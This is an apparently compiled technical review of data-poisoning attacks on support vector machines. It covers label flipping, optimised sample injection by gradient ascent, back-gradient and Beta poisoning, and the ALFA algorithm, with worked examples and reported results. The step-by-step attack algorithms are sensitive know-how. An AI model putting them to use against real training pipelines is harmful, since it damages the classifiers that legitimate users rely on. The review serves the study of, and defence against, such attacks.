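# Data poisoning by optimised relabelling: attacks on the training data of support vector machines

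## The classifier, its labels and the attacker

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The subject grew out of computer security. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first cases to worm-signature generators in 2006 and spam filters in 2008. The support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, soon became a standard subject for this research. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an adversary who controls some of the training data can subvert what the SVM learns. Two further attacks followed in 2012, one that adds samples and one that picks existing labels to change.

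### Learning from labelled samples

A supervised learner trains on samples that somebody has already labelled. Each sample pairs a list of numbers x, its features, with a label y, which is +1 or −1 in a two-class problem. For example, a scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one grey value per pixel, and its label might be +1 for a seven and −1 for a one. Training produces a function f that turns features into a score, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The training program has only the features and labels to work from, and the ordinary procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct.

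Practitioners divide their data into a training set to fit the classifier, a validation set to choose its settings, and a test set to estimate how well it will do on new samples. The clean test error is the share of untampered test samples that the classifier gets wrong. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used 100 samples for training, 100 for validation and the rest for testing, and repeated this over ten random splits. Their breast cancer dataset had 569 samples, which left 369 for testing. Training sets of about 100 samples are common in the literature on poisoned SVMs, so 20% of the labels can mean 20 labels.

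All of this depends on the assumption that training and test data come from the same source. Poisoning breaks that assumption by changing only the training data.

### The support vector machine

In its linear form the SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b, where the vector w sets the direction of the boundary and the number b its displacement. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. On either side runs a margin edge, where f(x) is +1 or −1, and the distance between the two edges is 2/‖w‖, so a short w means a wide margin. Training solves what textbooks call the primal problem:

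minimise over w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

Minimising the first term widens the margin. The second term sums the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero for a sample on the correct side of its margin edge and grows linearly as the sample moves the wrong way. The regularisation parameter C sets how heavily these violations count. As C increases, the SVM fits individual samples more closely and the margin tends to narrow.

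The same problem has a second form, the dual, which gives each training sample a weight αᵢ:

minimise over α:  ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ,  with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

The trained classifier is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, where the kernel k measures how similar two samples are. The linear kernel is the product xᵢ·x and gives the straight boundary. The RBF or Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), lets the SVM draw curved boundaries. It is 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. The choice of kernel matters to an attacker because it affects how much one sample can add to the score. A sample can add at most C under the RBF kernel, and its effect fades with distance, whereas its effect under the linear kernel grows with the size of the features and has no limit unless the features are bounded.

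Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, sort the training samples into three kinds by their weights αᵢ. A sample with αᵢ = 0 is called a reserve point and lies beyond its margin edge, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) > 1. Removing it and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged. A margin support vector has a weight strictly between 0 and C and lies exactly on the edge, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1. An error support vector has αᵢ = C and violates the margin, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1. Despite its name, an error support vector is still on the correct side of the boundary if yᵢ f(xᵢ) is between 0 and 1.

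### What one label weighs

A label flip changes the class label of an existing training sample and leaves its features alone. Since y becomes −y, the hinge loss under the current classifier goes from max(0, 1 − y f(x)) to max(0, 1 + y f(x)). The effect depends heavily on where the sample lies:

| y f(x) before the flip | Loss with the true label | Loss with the flipped label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
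| 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A sample well inside its own class, at y f(x) = 2, has a hinge loss of 0 before the flip and 3 afterwards. A sample close to the boundary, at 0.1, already has a high loss, and the flip raises it only slightly. The sample in the last row was misclassified before the flip, so the false label lowers its loss.

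These figures describe the old classifier, but the learner will refit on the flipped labels. In the refit, no sample's dual weight can exceed C, however absurd its label, but a flipped sample keeps that full weight for as long as it violates the margin. A sample that started at y f(x) = 2 violates the margin until its score has moved by 3, to the opposite margin edge, while one that started at 0.1 needs to move by only 1.1. An attacker may therefore prefer to flip samples that had no influence on the old classifier. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), describing the 2011 attack, gives the reason that non-support vectors are likely to become support vectors once their labels are flipped.

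In a small example, four samples lie on a line at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The left pair is labelled −1, the right pair is labelled +1, and C = 1. The SVM learns f(x) = x, with weight ½ on each inner sample and zero on each outer one. The attacker then flips the label of the sample at 2. With the new labels, f(x) = x has an objective value of ½ + 3 = 3.5. The constant f(x) = −1 has a value of 2, all of it from the sample at 1, and no other choice of w and b gives a lower value. The retrained SVM therefore assigns every sample to the negative class and misclassifies both samples whose true label is +1. The weight of the flipped sample rises from zero to at least ⅔. If the attacker had flipped the sample at 1 instead, the boundary would have been somewhere between 1 and 2, with at most one true label wrong. One flip in four is an extremely large budget, but the mechanism is the same in larger sets.

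### The attacker

A description of an attack should specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to cause as many errors as possible on clean samples, from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause errors on particular samples and leave the rest of the classifier's behaviour intact. NIST classes indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack, because widespread errors make the classifier useless to its legitimate users, and targeted poisoning as an integrity attack.

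An attacker with a targeted aim wants to change one chosen prediction, as when a loan applicant wants an approval. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study how few label flips can achieve this. In a set of handwritten digits, they found a zero that could be classified as a four after two flips among thousands of training samples. Their measure may understate the number of flips an attacker needs, because it requires only that some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the desired answer. Training a particular SVM on those labels might produce a different classifier.

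A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these, and a grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Most work on SVMs assumes a white-box attacker, although few real attackers know this much. Biggio, Corona and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a system's safety should not depend on unjustified secrets. They also point out that an attacker who lacks the training set can often collect a substitute from the same source, for example by recording network traffic. When the search for an attack is imperfect, white-box results show damage that an attacker with perfect knowledge can certainly do, but the worst case may be more severe.

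An attacker's capability is what they can do to the training data. Some attackers can change only labels, which Gupta and colleagues consider the practical case because label errors are common and labels often come from outside sources. Others can change features but not labels, which is called clean-label poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) argue that an attacker usually cannot access an existing database but may well be able to contribute new data to it, as when a security firm gathers malware from public repositories. The broadest model in use lets the attacker replace training samples, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats label flips and clean-label changes as special cases of it.

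The attacker's budget is the largest number or share of training samples that they may add or relabel. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, allow at most L flips and count every flip equally, whichever sample it changes. This is convenient, but in practice a reviewer may be more likely to notice a blatantly wrong label than a doubtful one. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) reports that altering only 5% of labels can reduce accuracy or make training unstable if the flips are carefully selected. Percentages need some care when comparing attacks, because twenty flips in a set of 100 corrupt 20% of it, whereas twenty additions enlarge the set to 120 and corrupt under 17%. A flip also replaces a true sample with a false one.

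Random label noise is the natural baseline. It models careless annotators, or an attacker who flips labels at random and needs no knowledge of the classifier. Random flips in both classes tend to pull the boundary in opposing directions and partly cancel out. An attacker can do more with the same number of flips by choosing samples whose effects add up, but this requires knowledge of the model and its training. Injecting samples gives the attacker even more freedom, because the attacker picks the features as well as the false label and can place a sample where no genuine one lies.

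### A problem inside a problem

The attacker cannot set w and b directly. The only lever is the data, and the learner will fit its best model to whatever data it receives. This makes the attack a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains another. Write D for the clean training set, T(D) for all the versions of it that the budget allows, θ for the model's parameters, 𝓛 for the learner's training objective and A for the attacker's measure of success:

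maximise over D′ in T(D):  A(θ*),  where θ* minimises 𝓛(θ; D′) over θ

In words: among all permitted training sets, find the one whose best-fitting model serves the attacker best. For an SVM and an attacker who flips labels to cause general damage, the unknown is a list z of n labels, and the problem becomes

maximise over z in {−1, +1}ⁿ:  Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f_z(xₖ))

where f_z is the SVM trained on the samples (xᵢ, zᵢ), and zᵢ differs from yᵢ for at most L of them.

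The sum runs over samples with their true labels, usually a validation set that the attacker has drawn from the same source as the training data. Paudice and colleagues use this setup, but with exactly p flips instead of at most L. Xiao and colleagues measure the damage on the training samples themselves, under their original labels, and include the margin term. Both use a loss instead of an error count, because the count changes only when a sample crosses the boundary and so gives a search little guidance. For a targeted attack, A rewards the chosen wrong answer on the target and good performance everywhere else.

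The inner problem is easy because SVM training is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. The full problem is harder because, as Cinà and colleagues observe, its two levels conflict. The learner minimises a loss and the attacker maximises one on data from the same distribution. To evaluate each candidate set of labels, the attacker has to train an SVM on it.

Trying every candidate is infeasible because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. At a million training runs per second, the search would take over 2 × 10¹⁷ years. Paudice and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which tests each remaining flip on its own, keeps the most harmful, and repeats. Choosing 20 flips this way takes 300 + 299 + … + 281 = 5,810 runs, which can be done in an afternoon or less. However, a greedy search can miss two flips that do little harm separately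 but a great deal together.

Xiao and colleagues class the search for the worst flips as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of samples. Gupta and colleagues show that the targeted version is hard too, using the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They build one training sample for each point and one for each link, along with a target whose prediction can change only if, for every link, the attacker flips the label of the link or of a point at one of its ends. Finding the fewest flips then amounts to finding the smallest cover. The argument works for boundaries through the origin, where b = 0. If b is free, the construction would need something more to constrain it. These hardness results concern the worst cases, and particular datasets can be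 much easier to solve exactly.

An attacker who injects samples has no finite list of candidates to search, because the features are continuous. Even if each of the 784 pixels of one false digit could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images to try. But continuous features give the attacker an advantage that labels don't, because a small change in the injected sample's features produces a small, predictable change in the trained SVM, as long as every training sample keeps its kind (reserve point, margin support vector or error support vector).

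## Adding one mislabelled sample and improving it by gradient ascent

The 2012 attack of Biggio and colleagues exploits this smooth response. The attacker copies a sample of one class, gives the copy the other class's label and adds it to the training set. The attacker then keeps the label fixed and changes the features in small steps, each in the direction that raises the SVM's hinge loss on a validation set fastest. In a set of sevens and ones, for example, the attacker might copy a seven (the attacked class), label it a one (the attacking class) and then alter its pixels.

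Write (xₐ, yₐ) for the added sample and αₐ for its dual weight. The attacker maximises

L(xₐ) = Σᵥ max(0, 1 − yᵥ f(xᵥ))

where v runs over the validation samples and f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus the added sample. The validation samples never change, so xₐ affects L only through f. L is not convex, which means that gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum well below the highest one.

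### How the SVM responds

Moving xₐ can change the SVM's score because the kernel values that involve xₐ change directly and retraining changes the weights αⱼ and the bias b. The 2012 method calculates the effect of retraining from the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy, so the attacker does not need to nudge each of the 784 pixels in turn and fit a new SVM each time.

With the shorthand Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), define for each training sample

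gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1 = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ αⱼ + yᵢ b − 1

After training, gᵢ is positive for reserve points, zero for margin support vectors and negative for error support vectors. The dual's balance condition, Σⱼ yⱼ αⱼ = 0, also holds.

Suppose that the added sample is an error support vector, as a badly mislabelled sample usually is, and that it moves so little that every sample keeps its kind. The reserve points keep a weight of 0, and the error support vectors, including the added sample, keep a weight of C. Only the bias and the weights of the margin support vectors can adjust. They have to adjust in a way that holds each margin support vector on its edge and preserves the balance. Differentiating both conditions with respect to one feature of xₐ gives

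Σₜ Qₛₜ ∂αₜ + yₛ ∂b + αₐ ∂Qₛₐ = 0  for every margin support vector s

Σₜ yₜ ∂αₜ = 0

where t also runs over the margin support vectors and ∂ means the derivative with respect to that feature. If there are m margin support vectors, these are m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns. The coefficients on the unknowns are the same for every feature, so the attacker inverts one matrix per step and reuses it for all 784 pixels.

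The last step is to carry the result over to the validation loss. Only validation samples with a positive hinge loss count, and for these

∂L = −Σᵥ (Σₛ Qᵥₛ ∂αₛ + yᵥ ∂b + αₐ ∂Qᵥₐ)

The final term in the brackets is the direct effect of the added sample, and the other two are the effect of the SVM's readjustment. The gradient formula printed in 2012 lacks the minus sign, so implementing it as printed would perform gradient descent instead of ascent. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a simplified version with the correct sign.

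The choice of kernel affects the gradient only through the kernel's derivative. The derivative of k(xᵢ, xₐ) with respect to xₐ is xᵢ for the linear kernel and 2γ k(xᵢ, xₐ)(xᵢ − xₐ) for the RBF kernel. Because the attacker differentiates with respect to the original features, the result is a set of pixel values even when the boundary is curved. Earlier attacks on non-linear kernel methods produced points in the abstract space that the kernel implies, which an attacker has no practical way to turn into data.

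### A worked example

The four samples at −2, −1, 1 and 2 from the earlier example show how these equations work and can mislead an attacker. The attacker copies the sample at 2 and labels the copy −1. With C = 1, the retrained SVM is f(x) = ⅔x − ⅓. Its boundary has moved from 0 to ½, but it still classifies all four genuine samples correctly. The margin support vectors are the genuine samples at −1 and 2, each with a weight of 5/9.

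The attacker now considers moving the copy to the right. The three equations give a rate of change of ⅓ for both weights and 0 for the bias. The two weights grow just fast enough to cancel the copy's increasing effect on the boundary, so the boundary does not move. The gradient of the validation loss is therefore zero, and a gradient search would stop here.

When the copy reaches 3⅓, both weights reach their limit of C and the two samples become error support vectors, which cannot compensate any further. The slope w then falls as the copy moves, reaching zero when the copy is at 4. At that point, the SVM assigns everything to the negative class and misclassifies half of the genuine samples.

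The boundary in this example is unusually rigid because two margin support vectors are enough to fix it in one dimension. In a space of 784 pixels, 100 training samples leave the boundary free to move in most directions, so nearly any change to the copy has some effect.

### Small steps and a bounded range

The equations hold only while the set of margin support vectors stays the same. A sample leaves this set when its weight reaches 0 or C, and another joins when its score reaches a margin edge. Either event changes the matrix, so the old gradient no longer describes how the SVM will respond.

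It is hard to calculate how far the added sample can go before this happens. A line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best, would require expensive retraining for the longer steps. Biggio and colleagues therefore use a small, constant step t and recompute everything after each one:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data, copy a sample of the attacked class and flip the copy's label.
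2. Update the SVM to include the copy, starting from the solution already found.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and scale it to length 1.
4. Move the copy a distance t along the gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss rises by less than a set threshold.

The search can stall if the copy starts too close to the attacking class, where its false label may fit so well that it becomes a reserve point. Its αₐ is then zero, and because every term of the gradient contains that factor, the attacker has no direction to follow. Biggio and Demontis's code for the attack, *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, returns a zero gradient in this case. When no margin support vectors remain, as happens between 3⅓ and 4 in the example, the code keeps only the direct term. The 2012 equations are inexact when the added sample lies on a margin edge, because its own condition then depends on its similarity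 to every other support vector, and the equations omit most of those terms.

A linear kernel creates a further problem, because a sample's influence does not fade with distance as it does under the RBF kernel. The kernel's derivative is the same everywhere, so it does not slow the sample as it moves outwards. Biggio and colleagues describe the error surface as unbounded and stop the search when the sample moves too far from the training data. The loss does have a ceiling, because the learner can always use a constant classifier, but the search may find no peak within the range of plausible data. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues give every feature a lower and an upper limit and move the sample back within those limits whenever a step takes it outside. Pixel values have natural limits of this kind.

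### Results on artificial data and digits

The first test used two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. Biggio and colleagues drew 25 training and 500 validation samples per class and set C to 1. They also trained an SVM for each possible position of the added sample in a square from −5 to 5, to map the damage and compare it with the path of the search. With the linear kernel, the search moved the sample to a corner of the smaller square it was confined to, from −4 to 4. With the RBF kernel, the sample stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the point of highest classification error on the map. This supports using hinge loss as a substitute for the error count, though only for one simple dataset.

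The main test used three pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. Each run had 100 training and 500 validation samples, a linear kernel and C = 1. In the runs shown, one added sample, less than 1% of the training set, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The changes to the images were visible and made each digit look more like the one it was falsely labelled as. The foot of the 7 straightened towards a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and a ring of noise made the 4 resemble a 0.

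The search begins with a mislabelled copy, so the starting error of 2–5% already includes the effect of the false label, and all of the later rise came from altering the pixels. Comparing the unaltered and altered copies is fair for an attacker who can add one sample, since both use the same budget and the same label.

The size of the rise is less certain. The 2012 paper presents these as exemplary runs, and the chapter by Biggio and colleagues adds that each was the best of five attempts from different starting points. In a second experiment, they averaged over many random training sets and did not restart the search. The attacker then had to add at least 4–6% of the training data, or about four to six samples instead of one, to reach an error of 15–20%. An attacker can restart the search and use the validation set to choose the best attempt, but the averaged figures are a better guide to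 what a typical attempt achieves.

The results also varied widely between runs, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small training and validation sets. With 100 training samples and C = 1, a single sample has more influence than it would normally have among thousands. The validation error also overstated the damage on the test set. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of validation samples, but another reason is that the attacker chose the sample specifically to increase the error on the validation set.

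*Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library SecML, which includes the attack, reports a smaller effect. It uses an RBF kernel on two-dimensional data, again with 100 training samples. Twenty optimised samples reduced accuracy on 100 test samples from 94% to 88%. This is a single demonstration, but it shows that the effect of adding one mislabelled digit to a linear SVM's training data does not carry over to every kernel and dataset.

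To add several samples, the 2012 attack optimises one at a time and adds each to the training set before starting on the next. Optimising them jointly might do more damage, but Biggio and colleagues left that to later work. They also named two practical obstacles. The attacker may not control the labels, as when the users of a spam filter decide which messages are spam. It may also be hard to turn the optimised features of an email back into a real message, a problem that doesn't arise for images whose features are pixel values.

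### Does the attacker need the training data?

The linear system contains the margin support vectors of the victim's own SVM, so the attacker needs the training data to write it down. Biggio and colleagues did not test whether substitute data would work instead, and the 2014 chapter again left this to future work. The gap matters with training sets this small, because two draws of 100 digits can produce quite different support vectors, and a sample tuned to one SVM may do much less damage to the other.

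Even an attacker with full knowledge may not find the most damaging sample, because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Demontis and colleagues later found that poisoned digits computed on substitute models sometimes did more damage than those computed on the victim's model. They attribute this to smoother substitutes, which can lead the search to a better maximum.

### Back-gradient optimisation

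The 2012 derivation is specific to the SVM, but the idea behind it applies to other learners. If a learner minimises a smooth, convex objective 𝓛, the gradient of 𝓛 with respect to the model's parameters is zero after training and must stay zero as the added sample moves. As with the SVM, differentiating this condition gives a linear system. Its matrix is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of 𝓛.

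In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) explain why this approach is impractical for larger models. With p parameters, storing the Hessian takes memory proportional to p² and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. They wanted to attack a neural network with more than 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian would have about 2 × 10¹¹ entries. Some methods avoid building the matrix, but they still require the learner to be trained to its optimum with high precision, and neural network training usually stops well before that.

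Their solution is to differentiate the training process itself. Suppose that the learner takes T steps of gradient descent, each of which changes the parameters from w to w − η∇𝓛, where η is the step size. The added sample influences every step, and the chain rule can trace its influence from the last step back to the first. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers them as it goes, by stepping back up the gradient. At each step it updates two running totals:

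dₓ ← dₓ − η d_w ∇ₓ∇_w𝓛

d_w ← d_w − η d_w ∇²_w𝓛

The total d_w starts as the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters. The total dₓ starts at zero and ends as the gradient that the attacker needs to move the sample. Each update multiplies a matrix by a vector, and the algorithm can approximate this product from two ordinary gradients without forming the matrix. The running time is proportional to T, which was between 60 and 200 in the reported settings.

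This extended gradient-based poisoning to learners that train by smooth updates, including neural networks, and to problems with more than two classes. On a spam dataset with 100 training samples, the attack raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data. The error of a small neural network rose to 25%. With ten classes of digits and 1,000 training samples, poisoning less than 6% of the data nearly doubled the error of logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The attacker could also cause a specific mistake. When the aim was to have eights classified as threes, less than 4% of poisoned data raised the error on eights from about 20% to 50%.

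The method removed the computational obstacle to attacking deep networks, which had motivated it, but the attack had little effect on the large network tested. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten samples to 1,000, the network's error rose only slightly, and the rise was insignificant. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% after random label flips. They describe the network test, which used three digit classes and five data splits, as a proof of concept. It does not show that deep networks are easy to poison, and it leaves open what a larger budget would do.

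### Beta poisoning

Back-gradient optimisation reduced the computation needed to solve the bilevel problem. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether an attacker needs to solve it at all to poison a linear classifier.

Their attack, Beta poisoning, places mislabelled samples where the attacked class is densest. It estimates the density at a point xₐ from a set S of n genuine samples of that class:

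P(xₐ) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖xₐ − x‖² / h)

The sum runs over the samples x in S, and h is the average distance between pairs of them. The attacker maximises P by gradient ascent and gives the resulting sample the other class's label. The classifier does not appear in the formula, so there is no inner problem and the attacker doesn't retrain anything. The attacker needs only other data from the same source, not the victim's training set.

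The algorithm also reduces the number of variables by building each poisoned sample as a weighted sum of randomly chosen genuine ones, xₐ = Σ βᵢxᵢ, and adjusting only the weights βᵢ. The attack is named after these weights. Fifteen weights were enough for digits with 784 pixels, and 30 for colour photographs with 3,072 features.

Beta poisoning places mislabelled samples in the dense centre of a class. Surprisingly, this is far from the region where the bilevel objective was highest in a two-dimensional illustration. The attack relies on the combined effect of many samples. A straight boundary cannot isolate a group of mislabelled samples in the middle of a class, so training must either leave a high loss on all of them or move the boundary into the genuine samples around them. Random label flips are less efficient because some of them fall in sparse regions, where they affect the boundary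 less.

Cinà and colleagues compared the two approaches on linear SVMs with C = 1 and C = 100. They used 400 training samples for the digits and 300 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Beta poisoning did about as much damage as the 2012 attack, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. It was also much faster, creating 100 poisoned digits in about 11 seconds, against 123 to 168 seconds for the 2012 attack. The gap was far wider for logistic regression on photographs, where the bilevel attack took 1.8 to 4.9 hours and Beta poisoning took less than ten seconds.

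These results support using the faster method when the attacker can add many samples to a linear classifier's training set. They also weaken the objection that poisoning requires knowledge of the training data, since Beta poisoning matched an attack that had this knowledge. They do not show that the heuristic comes close to the worst case, because the bilevel attacks in the comparison climb to local maxima, which are easier to match than the best solution. The timings are also for attacks whose added samples make up 20% of the enlarged training set, whereas the 2012 attack added a single digit image.

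The method depends heavily on a straight boundary. Gürsoy, Kara and Köprücü (2022), in *Beta poisoning attacks against machine learning models*, found it ineffective against neural networks, even after trying other ways of estimating the density. A likely reason is that a curved boundary can enclose the mislabelled samples without affecting the rest of the class. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found that simple distance rules can also filter out the poisoned samples, because they cluster tightly near the class mean.

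## Choosing which existing labels to flip: the ALFA algorithm

An attacker who can change labels but cannot add samples can only choose which existing samples to mislabel, and there are far too many combinations to check. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 samples by exhaustive search and stopped after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their alternative, ALFA (Adversarial Label Flip Attack), takes about three seconds on a training set of that size. It replaces the bilevel problem with a single minimisation, which it solves approximately by alternating between two easy problems.

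Each flip can have its own cost cᵢ, and the total cost cannot exceed a limit L. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert set every cost to 1 in their experiments, so L is the maximum number of flips allowed.

### From two problems to one

ALFA gives the attacker a different goal, one that no longer conflicts with the learner's. The attacker looks for labels that the original classifier finds badly wrong and the retrained classifier fits well. Write

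g(z, f) = ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − zᵢ f(xᵢ))

for the SVM's training objective when the labels are z and the classifier is f. If f_y is the SVM trained on the true labels and f_z the one trained on the altered labels, the attacker solves

minimise over z:  g(z, f_z) − g(z, f_y)

The first term is small when the new classifier fits the altered labels well, and the second is large when the old classifier fits them poorly. If the two classifiers disagree strongly about these labels, the new one must differ greatly from the old one, so it will probably misclassify many clean samples too.

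The attacker can search over labels and classifiers at the same time, without solving a separate inner problem, because f_z is by definition the classifier that minimises g(z, f) and the second term does not depend on the new classifier. For any given labels, the best classifier in this joint search is the one that the learner would train.

However, the formula no longer measures the damage the attacker wants to cause, because it contains no validation samples. A flexible classifier might achieve a low value by bending its boundary around the flipped samples and leaving the rest in place, which would do little harm on new data. But the attacker doesn't need a validation set, and the test errors in the experiments are not inflated by flips chosen to suit particular validation samples.

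### The doubled training set

ALFA makes a second copy of each of the n training samples, with the opposite label. Copies 1 to n have the true labels and copies n + 1 to 2n have the flipped ones. ALFA represents the choice of labels with an indicator qᵢ, which is 1 if copy i belongs to the poisoned training set and 0 if it doesn't. Each sample must have exactly one label, so qᵢ + qᵢ₊ₙ = 1.

Let ξᵢ be the hinge loss of copy i under the original SVM and εᵢ its hinge loss under the new one. The attacker's problem becomes

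minimise over q, w and b:  ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ qᵢ (εᵢ − ξᵢ)

where i runs over all 2n copies and the total cost of the selected flipped copies is at most L. The original SVM's margin term is a constant, so it drops out.

Requiring each qᵢ to be exactly 0 or 1 makes this an integer program, which is NP-hard in general. ALFA relaxes the requirement and lets qᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, so that a sample can temporarily be, say, 70% kept and 30% flipped. The algorithm then runs as follows:

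1. Train the original SVM, compute ξ for all 2n copies and set every ε to 0.
2. Hold ε fixed and find the best q, which is a linear program.
3. Hold q fixed and find the best w and b, which is a quadratic program. This is ordinary SVM training, except that each copy's loss counts in proportion to its qᵢ. Compute the new ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.
5. Sort the flipped copies by their indicators and flip the corresponding labels, starting with the highest, until the budget runs out.

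Once the first real classifier is in place, neither step can raise the objective. The search usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds, with one SVM training run per round, while the greedy search described earlier would need thousands of training runs.

A copy with qᵢ = 0 has no weight in the quadratic program, so the solver may return any sufficiently large value for its εᵢ. An implementation therefore has to compute the correct value from the new w and b. The pseudocode for the last step also mistakenly adds up the indicators instead of the costs. When every cost is 1, the linear program has already kept the sum of the indicators within the budget, so the loop as printed would flip every label in the training set.

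### The first pass by hand

With equal costs, the linear program reduces to a ranking. Flipping a sample changes the attacker's objective in proportion to a score, which is

(old loss if flipped − old loss if kept) − (new loss if flipped − new loss if kept)

"Old" refers to the original SVM and "new" to the current one. The program flips the samples with the highest positive scores, up to the budget. Its solution is therefore all zeros and ones, apart from ties, and the relaxation doesn't change the optimal value in this step. With unequal costs, the program ranks samples by score per unit of cost, and at most one sample needs a fractional value.

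In the first pass, all the new losses are zero, so only the first bracket remains, which is the change in hinge loss that a flip causes under the original SVM. Samples with y f(x) = 2, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5 score 3, 2.2, 0.8 and −1. With a budget of two, the first pass flips the samples at 2 and 1.2. It would never flip the sample at −0.5, because its score is negative. The score always rises with y f(x), so the first pass picks the samples furthest on the correct side of the boundary.

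### What later passes correct

The first pass does not account for how retraining will change the SVM. Flipping a sample far from the boundary may be a poor choice if the retrained SVM can leave the boundary where it was and incur a high loss on that sample. From the second pass onwards, the second bracket of the score corrects for this, so a sample keeps a high score only if the new classifier has moved substantially towards its false label.

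Six samples on a line illustrate the correction. Two are negative, at −2 and −1, and four are positive, three at 1 and one at 3. With C = 1, the original SVM is f(x) = x. The attacker can flip one label.

| Sample | True label | First-pass score | Second-pass score | Third-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 1⅓ | 3 |
| 1 (three samples) | +1 | 2 | 0 | −1½ |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | ⅔ | −1½ |

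The first pass flips the sample at 3. The retrained SVM is f(x) = ⅔x + ⅓, with its boundary at −½, and it still classifies all six genuine samples correctly because the three positive samples at 1 hold the boundary in place. In the second pass, the sample at 3 scores only ⅔, and the sample at −1 has the highest score. Flipping the sample at −1 moves the boundary to somewhere between −2 and −1, so the SVM now misclassifies that sample. Any position in this range is equally good for the learner, and the third pass uses the midpoint to compute its scores. It selects the same flip, so the algorithm stops.

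ALFA has stopped too early. If the attacker flips the sample at −2 instead, the SVM assigns everything to the positive class and misclassifies both genuine negatives. This flip also gives a better value of ALFA's objective, −1 against −½. ALFA misses it because it changes the labels and the classifier in turn, and neither change alone improves on the flip at −1. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert call their solutions "near-optimal", but alternating does not guarantee this. An attacker could run the search from several starting points and keep the best result, as in the attack that adds samples.

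### Twenty flips on artificial data

The experiments compare ALFA with three simpler rules. Random flipping chooses samples uniformly. Nearest-first flips the samples closest to the boundary, like a careless annotator who mislabels difficult cases. Furthest-first flips those furthest from the boundary, like a malicious annotator who mislabels obvious cases. Furthest-first resembles ALFA's first pass, but it uses only distance, so it may waste flips on samples that lie far out on the wrong side of the boundary.

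Xiao, Xiao and Eckert began with two patterns in the plane, one with a straight border between the classes and one with a parabolic border. They flipped 20 of 100 training labels and measured the error on 800 test samples:

| Pattern and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
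| Linear pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

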